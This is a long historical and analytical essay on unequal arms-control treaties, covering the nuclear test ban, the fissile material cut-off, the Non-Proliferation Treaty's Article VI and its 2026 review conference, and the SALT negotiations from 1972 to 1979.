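The United States had conducted about 23 tests for every Chinese one, and the treaty let each state keep what it had learned. Weapon designers use old test data to check the computer codes that calculate how a warhead explodes. If a code reproduces the measured results of many different explosions, designers can rely on it more when they assess an aging warhead or a small design change. In the 1990s the United States built the Stockpile Stewardship program on this principle, with supercomputers, powerful lasers and X-ray machines. It also conducts subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms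 Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the five powers consider these experiments compatible with the treaty because they take it to ban only tests that produce such a reaction.

The ratio of tests exaggerates the American advantage, since designers learn less from the thousandth test than from the fortieth. It also doesn't account for what allies share. Britain had tested no more often than China, but it had access to American weapons information and conducted its later tests in Nevada. Simulation has limits even for the United States. Its designers can be fairly confident about warheads close to those already tested, but much less so about radically new ones, so the ban preserved the American lead while making it harder to extend.

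The timing of China's tests helps explain why it signed a treaty that froze this difference. China and France strained the negotiations, which began in January 1994, by announcing that they needed more tests before accepting a ban (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. In a statement circulated by the IAEA as *中华人民共和国常驻国际原子能机构代表团1996年8月1日的信函* (1996), its government said that more than thirty years of work had produced a small and effective force for self-defense. It presented the moratorium as a response to the wishes of states without nuclear weapons and a practical step toward disarmament.

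Staying out would also have isolated China. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China signed on the first day, immediately after the United States. The ministry adds that a later conference may consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes, which Chinese negotiators had wanted to keep as an option. The treaty could not enter into force until 44 named states had ratified it, so signing carried less risk than it seemed to. The official account cites only China's commitment to disarmament, but these circumstances suggest that China had learned enough from testing to tolerate its remaining inferiority, and that refusing would have damaged its standing more than signing.

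India was now closer to the position China had been in in 1963. It had tested only once, in 1974, and it rejected a ban that set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm. India and Pakistan each conducted a short series of tests in 1998.

### The ban in 2025 and 2026

The treaty is still not in force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it takes effect had not. They include the United States and China, which have signed but never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the major powers have relied on voluntary moratoria.

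In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis". In 2026, American officials alleged that China had carried out a very low-yield explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October that the seismic data were inconclusive and that no state was openly violating the treaty.

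Monitoring stations may miss a very small explosion, especially a "decoupled" one, meaning one set off in a large cavity that muffles its shock. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognize such tests. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could examine a suspicious site at short notice, but the United States, China and others would first have to ratify it.

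The United States, the stronger party, is now complaining of inequality. If China is testing secretly while the United States abstains, the same rule is limiting only the United States. But open testing would be a poor response. China has far fewer past test results, so it could learn more from each new explosion. If countries generally resumed testing, the American lead would probably shrink faster than a few tiny secret tests could reduce it.

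### The fissile material cut-off

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A ban on producing either for weapons would eventually limit how many bombs a state could make. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a "non-discriminatory" and verifiable treaty banning this production. The task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision.

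Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador to the conference, then spent more than a year consulting the members on the terms for negotiations. In March 1995 he reported the Shannon mandate, which provided for a committee to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. The members disagreed on whether the treaty should also cover material produced in the past. Shannon's report recorded the disagreement without resolving it and left every delegation free to raise the issue once talks began. This let governments with opposite aims accept the same mandate.

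The nuclear powers mostly wanted to leave existing stocks out of the treaty. By the end of the 1990s the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced that they no longer produced fissile material for weapons, and the two largest had more than they needed. They would therefore lose little by giving up future production. They also had a practical argument, since nobody can easily verify decades of past production. American records of plutonium made and used have a gap of more than two metric tons, enough for hundreds of bombs, even though the United States was auditing its own records. Supporters of including stocks replied that a treaty without them would do nothing for disarmament and would reward the states that had produced the most.

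Pakistan has been the most persistent objector. In May 2009 the conference agreed on a program of work that included talks on the Shannon mandate, but Pakistan then blocked the talks from starting. It argues that a ban on future production alone would make its disadvantage in fissile material against India permanent. A 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporters strengthened this objection by letting India import uranium for civilian reactors and so keep more of its own for weapons. India also has several tons of plutonium from power reactors, some of it not subject to international inspection. Pakistan wants the treaty to address such stocks.

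India and Pakistan have arsenals of similar size, so Pakistan's case rests mainly on what India could build later from material it already has. Delay also benefits Pakistan, which has continued to produce plutonium and enriched uranium while the talks have been blocked, though its objection may still be sincere. The underlying dispute is about what "non-discriminatory" means. India and the established powers take it to mean the same prohibition for all, while Pakistan asks what the prohibition would leave each side able to do.

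### Stock, flow and use limits

The test bans and the cut-off are different types of limit. A stock limit caps what a party holds, a flow limit restricts what it may add, and a use limit restricts what it may do with its holdings. The cut-off would be a flow limit. A test ban is a use limit because it prohibits test explosions but leaves the state free to keep its weapons and make more.

Suppose a larger state holds 500 units of some weapon material and a smaller state holds 50. The same rule for both can have three quite different results.

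| Rule for both states | Larger state | Smaller state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on production (flow) | 500 | 50 | 10:1 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 (stock) | Must cut to 100 | May grow from 50 to 100 | 2:1 falling to 1:1 |
| Ban on one type of use | 500, may grow | 50, may grow | 10:1 at first, then open |

The production ban preserves the 10 to 1 ratio. If the material decays or wears out at the same rate in both states, both stocks shrink but the ratio stays the same. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so even the absolute gap would shrink very slowly. The equal ceiling makes only the larger state give anything up. The use ban leaves both stocks intact, and its effect depends on which state still needs the prohibited activity.

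It doesn't follow that the smaller state should reject a production ban, because the alternative is a future in which both sides may go on building. Let the larger state hold *a* units and add *x* a year without a treaty, and let the smaller hold *b* and add *y*. After *t* years the ratio would be

(*a* + *xt*)/(*b* + *yt*),

which is higher than today's *a*/*b* whenever *x*/*y* > *a*/*b*. In the example, a freeze protects the smaller state's share if the larger one would otherwise build more than ten times as fast. If they would add 100 and 5 units a year, ten years without a treaty would leave them with 1,500 and 100, a ratio of 15 to 1. This was Kato Tomosaburo's reasoning in 1921, when he accepted a lower limit because the Americans could outbuild Japan.

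With additions of 50 and 20 a year, the stocks would instead reach 1,000 and 250. The ratio would fall to 4 to 1, but the gap would grow from 450 units to 750. Whether the smaller state should accept a freeze depends on what it needs the material for. If it has to match the larger state in a long war of attrition, it may care most about the ratio. If it needs only enough to retaliate after an attack, what matters is whether 50 units will suffice. A freeze may then be attractive because it also stops the larger state from building the means to destroy those units.

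A weaker party can also gain when the rule stops states below it from catching up. China's acceptance of the test ban in 1996 put pressure on India as well as on China. The weaker party may also be able to finish what it needs before the rule takes effect, as China did with its last tests, although a long negotiation then encourages the activity the treaty is meant to end. Pakistan has reason to doubt that a cut-off would help it in any of these ways. It is still adding to its stock of fissile material, and it expects India to be able to turn reactor plutonium into weapons after production stops. The ratio between the two countries could then get worse for Pakistan even under a treaty meant to freeze it.

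## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a promise to disarm in return for unequal rights

Both test bans gave every party the same rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, openly gives five nuclear powers rights that it denies to everyone else, yet almost every state has joined it. Article VI presents the inequality as temporary by obliging the parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

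### Two classes and a cut-off date

The treaty identifies the privileged states by a date instead of naming them. Article IX, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then. The superpowers presented their drafts in August 1967, after the cutoff, so no other state could still qualify by testing a device.

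| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons | No prohibition | May not make or acquire them |
| Transfers | May not hand over weapons or help others make them | May not receive weapons or seek help in making them |
| Inspection | None required | Required for all peaceful nuclear material |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Same right | Same right |
| Negotiating disarmament | Same duty | Same duty |
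| Amending the treaty | Each can block | Can block only while on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

The 1922 naval ratio explicitly ranked Japan third. A cut-off date is less blunt because it only records what happened in the past, but it is also stricter for the states it excludes. Japan could ask for a better ratio at the next conference, while a state that had not tested a bomb before 1967 can never meet the treaty's cut-off. Even after its 1974 test, India could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving up its program.

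The treaty is formally equal on nuclear energy and disarmament talks but formally unequal on nuclear weapons. Negotiators could not hide this inequality, so they had to offer a reason to accept it.

### The Versailles precedent

The victors of the First World War had given a similar reason in 1919. Part V of the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. According to its preamble, Germany accepted these limits "to render possible the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments" of all nations. In a letter to the German delegation that June, the Allies also described the limits as a first step toward general disarmament.

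Germany had to sign anyway, so the Allies did not need the promise to obtain its consent. The wording seemed to commit them to nothing, since it contained no figures or dates and a preamble normally states a treaty's purpose without creating a separate duty. French governments later argued that they had never promised to disarm on Germany's timetable, and they had a legal case. But the Allies had put their reason for limiting German arms in writing, which gave Germany a grievance when they did not disarm themselves. German governments quoted the preamble in their demands for equality of rights from 1919 to 1933.

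### From the preamble to Article VI

The NPT began as a simpler idea. In 1961 Ireland sponsored a UN resolution envisaging a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to pass on their weapons and other states would promise not to acquire them. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) traces how disarmament became part of the bargain. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty that would have "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and be a step toward general disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament.

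The United States and the Soviet Union first had to settle their dispute over plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which took until late 1966. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as the Allies had done in 1919.

American officials knew this would not satisfy the others. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* reproduces their internal papers, which describe a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". India and Sweden had proposed a package that tied non-proliferation to specific measures, including a complete test ban and an end to producing fissile material for weapons. The two superpowers and Britain replied that insisting on such measures would make any treaty impossible.

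Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, found the compromise. He accepted that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements with one another, because nobody can guarantee the outcome of a negotiation, but he wanted the treaty's binding articles to include a promise to try. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) contains his speech of 19 September, in which he conceded that this would be "an imperfect obligation since it would not be accompanied by sanctions", but thought it would still be more than a statement of intention.

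His draft was stronger than the article the parties eventually signed. It required "each nuclear-weapon State" to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance". It also listed the subjects for negotiation: an end to all nuclear tests and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the removal of the weapons and their delivery systems from national arsenals.

The final Article VI instead obliges "each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and bring about nuclear disarmament. It omits Mexico's list and the demand for speed, although Sweden later obtained the phrase "at an early date" for the end of the arms race. The most important change is probably in who bears the duty. Castañeda had written a special duty for the privileged states, and the superpowers turned it into one that Mexico and the United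 States share equally. This made the article formally equal and let a nuclear power answer any complaint by saying that disarmament was everybody's responsibility.

The superpowers made the concession with little difficulty. *Status Report on NPT Negotiations*, an October 1967 memorandum from the head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to the Secretary of State, called the Mexican amendments "a fall-back for which we have been preparing". He expected that accepting them in a modified form would win over influential members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, who would then support the treaty at the UN. The memorandum also reported a sympathetic Soviet reaction. When the revised draft appeared in January 1968, the British delegate told the committee that it had grown from eight articles to eleven and that proposals from the committee had very largely shaped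 it.

Harries argues that the non-nuclear states settled for so little because most of them valued the security of having non-nuclear neighbors too much to risk the treaty for specific disarmament measures. Under the rule for acceptance, V was already far above N, and the remaining obstacle was S, the status cost. The nuclear powers only had to reduce S enough for the others to sign, and a duty to negotiate was enough. To get more, a state needed a credible threat to stay out of the treaty, which India had and carried out.

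### Technology, inspections and a time limit

Castañeda also argued that countries giving up nuclear experiments should receive the benefits of other countries' experiments. Article IV therefore recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. This was a material gain, partly because the equipment that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for vast construction projects. Castañeda said that no issue worried the non-nuclear countries more, but none of them ever obtained such an explosion.

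Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to open their peaceful nuclear industries to IAEA inspection. West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that inspectors might take commercial secrets, and that American and British competitors would escape the cost and disruption. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect every American nuclear facility except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the other three nuclear powers eventually followed.

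These offers are nearly useless for catching cheating. A nuclear-weapon state may legally make bombs in the facilities it has excluded, so inspectors prove little by confirming that it doesn't make them in a power station. The agency has inspected only a few of the facilities open to it. But the offers let a German or Japanese minister say that American companies would have to admit inspectors too. They reduced S with almost no burden on the states that made them, and at least partly answered the commercial objection.

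Non-nuclear states also wanted to be able to revisit the bargain. Article VIII provided for a review conference after five years, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority asked for them. British diplomats told West Germany that this clause was a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear states if they made no progress toward disarmament. Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, saw that the clause had no means of enforcement and asked what was supposed to happen after an unsatisfactory review. Her delegation tried and failed to make lack of progress an explicit ground for leaving the treaty.

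A time limit gave them more leverage. The Italian ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and asked for a more flexible one of steel. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, said he could not bind the younger generation forever. American officials told a German diplomat that they could not propose a limit themselves but would not object if West Germany persuaded another delegation to do so. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits German and Italian diplomacy with helping to secure the 25-year limit.

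Even this leverage was weaker than it sounds. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to extend the treaty, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It gave no option to let the treaty end, and a majority could decide for all parties.

### Who signed and who refused

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's list of the votes shows that India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, which the treaty placed in the privileged class. France and China did not join until 1992.

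Some of the angriest objections came from American allies. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading figure on the West German right, called the treaty "a new Versailles" of "cosmic dimensions". In March 1967 Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, admitted to the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to get countries to "sign on to third-class nuclear status". Japan and Italy raised similar concerns more politely. When Japan signed in 1970, its government declared that eliminating nuclear weapons should eventually end the treaty's discrimination.

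West Germany and Japan still signed, and ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976. Both were under American nuclear protection, and they negotiated over it while demanding a commitment to disarmament. West Germany wanted more say in NATO's nuclear planning, and Japan was discussing the terms of its own guarantee. Each government needed the guarantee for its defense and the disarmament pledge for its domestic politics, so its interest in disarmament was not a pretense.

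India had no such guarantee. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. At a dinner in October 1967, the American congressman Chet Holifield said that a joint or parallel American and Soviet guarantee to India was "probably essential". India never received one, kept insisting on the package deal and refused to sign, although Harries notes that it was already moving toward a bomb of its own. A U.S. State Department note on the Vladivostok summit shows that in November 1974, six months after India's test, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to press unnamed "laggards" to sign.

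West Germany, Japan and India were all offered the same disarmament pledge in Article VI, so the pledge cannot explain why they chose differently. American protection probably explains much of the difference, though West Germany and Japan had also lost a war and depended on the United States in many other ways. Although a promise to disarm could make signing less damaging to a country's status, it gave India no protection from China.

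### Whether Article VI requires disarmament

Lawyers disagree about what Article VI requires. Some read it narrowly as an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by negotiating in good faith even if the talks fail. Others read it broadly as an obligation of result, which a state meets only once the parties have disarmed.

Much of the negotiating record favors the narrow reading. Castañeda proposed a duty to negotiate because a duty to agree was impossible, and Myrdal conceded that promising agreements would "hardly be feasible in legal terms". In January 1968 the British minister Fred Mulley used similar words, accepting an obligation "to participate fully in the negotiations required by article six" (quoted in *David Lowry on Disarmament, the NPT, and Modernization*).

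The International Court of Justice adopted the broad reading of Article VI in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, the court unanimously added that states must both pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them, which it called "an obligation to achieve a precise result". Critics point out that nobody had asked the court about Article VI and that advisory opinions do not bind states. Defenders reply that the article names the goal of the negotiations, so a state that never intends to reach it can't be negotiating in good faith. They can also cite the usual rules of treaty interpretation, which give more weight to the text and the parties' later agreements than to speeches made during drafting.

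The narrow reading seems to fit the words better, but it doesn't excuse the nuclear powers. A state that refuses for years to negotiate breaks even an obligation of conduct, and in the treaty's first half-century the five never negotiated jointly to reduce their arsenals. They also can't easily argue that nuclear disarmament has to wait for general disarmament, because Castañeda had objected to wording in the preamble that made one depend on the other, and Article VI lists them as separate subjects of negotiation.

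No court has decided whether any state is in breach. BASIC's *Is UK disarmament quite so irrelevant?* describes how the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to bring the nuclear-armed states before the World Court. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split evenly, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

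### The promises of 1995 and 2000

The 25-year limit gave the non-nuclear states their best bargaining position in May 1995, when the parties met in New York to decide on the treaty's extension. Each of the five nuclear powers argued that it had met its obligations, according to the Acronym Institute, and Britain welcomed the end of the nuclear arms race. Some non-aligned states wanted another fixed period, after which the nuclear powers would have had to ask for an extension again. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

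In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and principles calling for a complete test ban by 1996, early talks on a fissile material cut-off, and systematic reductions in nuclear arms. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban and the cut-off remain stalled, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

The non-nuclear states had exchanged an enforceable deadline for promises they could not enforce. They also gained something of value, because a permanent treaty binds their neighbors permanently too. Harries thinks the security benefit of the extension was indisputable, but he describes the time limit as a pressure valve that the extension closed. After 1995, only Article VI supported the claim that the inequality was temporary.

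The review conference of 2000 tried to make that claim more believable. It agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. This was the first time they had promised disarmament itself. In 1967, Castañeda had thought it impossible to ask for such a promise. But the steps were political commitments, and several soon failed. The US Senate had already rejected the test ban in 1999, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses, which one of the steps was to preserve.

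### Fewer warheads, the same two classes

The nuclear powers can defend their record by pointing to the fall in warhead numbers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. In recent years it has had about 12,000, more than four-fifths below the peak.

Article VI explains only part of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. They grew by about three-quarters in the treaty's first eighteen years and shrank when the Cold War ended, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral decisions by each. In *The Road to Prohibition*, a thesis on nuclear hierarchy, Egeland (2017) remarks that the endless diplomatic meetings on disarmament seldom produce "materially significant agreements". The decline has also slowed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian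 strategic forces expired in February 2026, and China is building up its arsenal.

The cuts also did little to reduce the inequality in status between members. A country with no nuclear weapons is safer if others have 12,000 warheads than if they have 70,000, so the cuts raised the treaty's material value. But that country would remain in the lower class of members until the number reached zero. The two sides can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same record fulfills the pledge.

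The treaty has held up better than its pledge to disarm. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts only five that acquired them after the treaty was signed, including South Africa, which later gave them up. It adds that the treaty's share of the credit is open to debate. North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal, and it did not do so over Article VI. States evidently stay for the security benefits, even when they feel cheated on disarmament.

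### The ban treaty and the 2026 conference

Some of the dissatisfied states wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments voted to adopt in 2017. It bans possession for all its members, with no privileged class. Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, traces the treaty to frustration with the nuclear powers' progress and notes that its supporters regard it as complementary to the NPT. It entered into force in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither have Germany and Japan, which still depend on American protection. The treaty achieves formal equality because the states that would have to give something up have not joined it.

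The NPT's review process has stalled. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, as did the one that closed in New York on 22 May 2026. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The last obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

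Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. The dispute over Iran probably did cause the deadlock on the final day, as Goodman argues, but it doesn't explain why the draft had so few defenders by then.

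According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft of the conference's outcome document dropped passages that had called disarmament urgent, criticized the expansion and modernization of arsenals, and affirmed that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. An earlier draft had also required the nuclear powers to answer questions about their national reports in every review cycle. The final draft asked them to present reports in the next cycle only, in a "private plenary" and without the interactive discussion. Many non-nuclear states suspected the nuclear powers of lobbying for these cuts, and Elbahtimy found widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters about whether the text passed. The American delegate said his government had been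 ready to accept the text.

Iran's delegate also used Article VI. Facing accusations about his country's nuclear program, he called the failure of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. Harries had warned in 2015 that demands for disarmament can give cover to states that want to undermine non-proliferation. Germany had used the Versailles preamble in a similar way. Without Article VI, states could not have made this argument against the nuclear powers, but Harries doubts that enough states would have signed the treaty.

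Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume they could neglect their side of the bargain and others would still keep theirs. In November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review conference is due in 2031.

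## From SALT to New START: equal ceilings with freedom to mix

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate about their arsenals, and their first agreement on long-range missiles cites that article in its preamble. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed this Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze missile launchers for five years at about 2,360 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The US Senate objected to the unequal limits, and from 1974 the two governments negotiated over equal ceilings, which each side could fill with the weapons it preferred.

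### The unequal freeze of 1972

Those totals don't appear in the agreement. Its main articles, reproduced in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), bar both sides from starting new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each side kept what it had built or begun, which meant 1,054 launchers for the United States and, by American estimates, 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A protocol on submarines sets openly unequal numbers. It started from 656 launchers at sea for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, and let them rise to 710 and 950 if each side retired an equal number of older launchers. The extra 54 and 210 therefore changed the mix without raising either side's total.

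The freeze left out several American advantages. It did not cover bombers, of which the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union. It also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the Americans had been deploying MIRVed missiles since 1970, while the Soviets had not yet begun. It excluded American aircraft based in Europe and Asia, as well as British and French nuclear weapons, all of which could reach Soviet territory.

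The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, tried to put part of this on the record. He declared on 17 May that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, and that the Soviet Union could add submarines if the allies built more. He said the higher Soviet limit only partly made up for the imbalance at sea, and he wanted later talks to deal with American submarine bases abroad. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning, and both men repeated their statements on the day of the signing. The two governments had agreed on unequal numbers but not on what the difference was meant to offset. Japan's government could show its critics the fortification freeze in Article XIX in 1922, but the Nixon administration could point only to weapons that the agreement did not mention.

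### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the talks, attached a condition to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces inferior to the Soviet Union's. The Senate adopted his amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*. The administration supported the amendment, and a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) described its support as an effort to mollify hard-line critics.

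The United States led in warheads and bombers, yet its senators insisted on equality in launchers, where it was behind. Status explains some of this, since anyone could compare the Soviet total of 2,360 with the American 1,710. But Jackson also had a material argument, because the American advantages that offset the gap might not last. Kissinger later conceded to Brezhnev that the American lead in MIRVed missiles was temporary. Once the Soviet Union caught up in that technology, its extra launchers, many of them for larger missiles, would carry extra warheads.

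The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) collects Jackson's speeches from that summer. He wanted to balance ICBMs, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers together, and he said that in the long run there was "no substitute for equal numbers of launchers taking account of throw weight differentials". Because Soviet missiles could lift heavier payloads, he was asking for much more than equal totals. The negotiators later agreed to equal numbers of launchers without accounting for throw weight.

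An unequal freeze was easier to accept because it was temporary. Secretary of State William Rogers described the agreement as limited in scope and time when he submitted it to Nixon, in a letter published by the U.S. State Department (1972). Under Article VII, the agreement's terms would not prejudice later negotiations, a provision much like the reservation Japan had used in 1930.

### The choices at Vladivostok

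The US State Department minutes of Gerald Ford's meeting with Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974 record five ways they could deal with the gap.

| Proposal | Launchers | MIRVed missiles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the 1972 freeze | Soviet lead | No limit | Brezhnev's first preference |
| Lasting differences in both | Soviet lead | American lead | Kissinger liked it but thought it politically impossible |
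| Equality in public, with a private American letter | 2,400 each, with the US staying lower until the end of 1985 | Not specified in the offer | Kissinger refused the letter |
| Staggered limits | US 2,200 and USSR 2,400 through 1983, then 2,400 each | American lead at first, then 1,320 each | American proposal |
| Equality throughout | 2,400 each | 1,320 each | Both accepted |

The staggered limits would offset a Soviet advantage in launchers with an American advantage in MIRVed missiles until the end of 1983, after which both differences would disappear. Ford thought he could persuade Congress to accept this if the agreement itself promised equality by 1985. To reach 2,400, however, the United States would have to delay some new bombers and submarines and keep obsolete B-52s and Polaris submarines in service, largely so that the totals matched.

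Soviet negotiators had asked for equal security, meaning limits that allowed for geography and for all the forces a country faced. When Brezhnev offered equal numbers from the start, he said the figures had no practical significance for the Americans because the Soviet Union never intended to attack them. Gromyko called giving up the 200-launcher difference an "enormous concession". Kissinger put little military value on the extra 200, so the concession mattered much more to Ford politically than to his generals. The Soviet Union gained the right to match the American total of MIRVed missiles, which Kissinger had described as the basic point of the American proposal.

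### What the leaders set aside

To reach equal totals, the leaders had to leave out most of what each considered unequal. The Soviets stopped insisting that American forward bases count. Ford helped by reluctantly offering to give up the nuclear submarine base at Rota in Spain after 1983. Kissinger proposed to confirm the Rota offer in a letter, "just as we did as regards the 54 Titans", though he had told Brezhnev only the day before that a private letter on launcher totals would be dangerous. He was referring to a private 1972 assurance that the United States would not replace its old Titan missiles with submarine launchers, although the protocol allowed it to. The published limit of 710 submarine launchers had therefore been higher than the number the Americans planned to use.

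Negotiators had earlier considered caps of 180 MIRVed heavy missiles, 250 new B-1 bombers and 288 launchers in Trident submarines. Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to ask for complete freedom to mix instead. Ford replied that if the Soviets could put multiple warheads on as many heavy missiles as they liked, the Americans should be able to arm their bombers as they liked. Brezhnev objected that a plane with ten missiles could hardly count as one weapon. Ford pointed out that a heavy missile with many warheads raised the same problem.

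According to a second set of US State Department minutes, they came close to a trade the next morning. The United States would give up bomber-launched missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers, and the Soviet Union would put multiple warheads on no more than 200 heavy missiles. Kissinger said that 200 or 300 would make no strategic difference, but that a cap would have "significant symbolic importance" in the United States. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his colleagues that they would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev and Gromyko still wanted to keep the right to exceed 200, and the two sides dropped both limits. Kissinger then offered to bet any amount that the Soviets would never exceed 200. By 1990 they declared 308 heavy missiles, counted at ten warheads each.

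The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* of December 1974 records that each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers), and that up to 1,320 of its missiles could be MIRVed. Each side would be "free to determine the composition of the aggregate", except that neither could build new ICBM launchers. The limits would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985.

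One sentence in this short document, which counted any air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometers as a separate delivery vehicle, caused years of trouble. Ford had spoken only of ballistic missiles, but the Soviet draft dropped the word "ballistic." *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that the new wording would include the American cruise missile then in development. One bomber could carry 10 to 20 of these missiles, and at 20 per plane, 120 bombers would have used up the whole American ceiling. Lodal urged Kissinger to challenge the wording, but it stayed in the agreed text. The two sides also disagreed about whether the new Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber. They had hoped to sign a treaty in 1975 but did not sign one until 1979.

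### Differences return in SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the ceiling of 2,400, to be lowered to 2,250 during 1981. The two governments exchanged data on their forces at the signing, which the Soviet side had never done before.

| Forces in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
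| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |

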